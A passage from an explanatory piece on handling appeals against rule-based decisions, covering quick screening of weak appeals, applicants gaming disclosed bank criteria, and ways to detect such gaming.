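Some UK bodies have responded with word limits and fixed templates. A form on which appellants state which fact or rule is wrong, and what supports this, would also allow a quick first check. If a ten-minute check removed two-thirds of the weak appeals and only 5% of the strong ones, the total time would fall from 16,000 hours to about 9,500, and corrections from 2,000 to 1,900. If it removed 30% of the strong ones, corrections would fall to 1,400. The organisation should therefore send a random sample of the rejected appeals to full review.

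Gaming is a different problem because it makes the assessment less accurate. If a bank discloses that it refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, an applicant could move a debt into a relative's name for a month. The ratio would improve, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay. Secrecy is an imperfect defence because it hampers one-time appellants more than repeat ones. An agent with 100 clients, each entitled to 50 reruns, could run 5,000 tests and work out most of the rule.

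A better defence against gaming is to show each person their own data but require proof before changing it. The case for keeping fraud checks secret is stronger, since knowing them mainly helps people who want to avoid detection. A bank can look for gaming by checking whether applicants' ratios start to bunch just below 40%, and whether people who won their appeals default more often than others with the same score.
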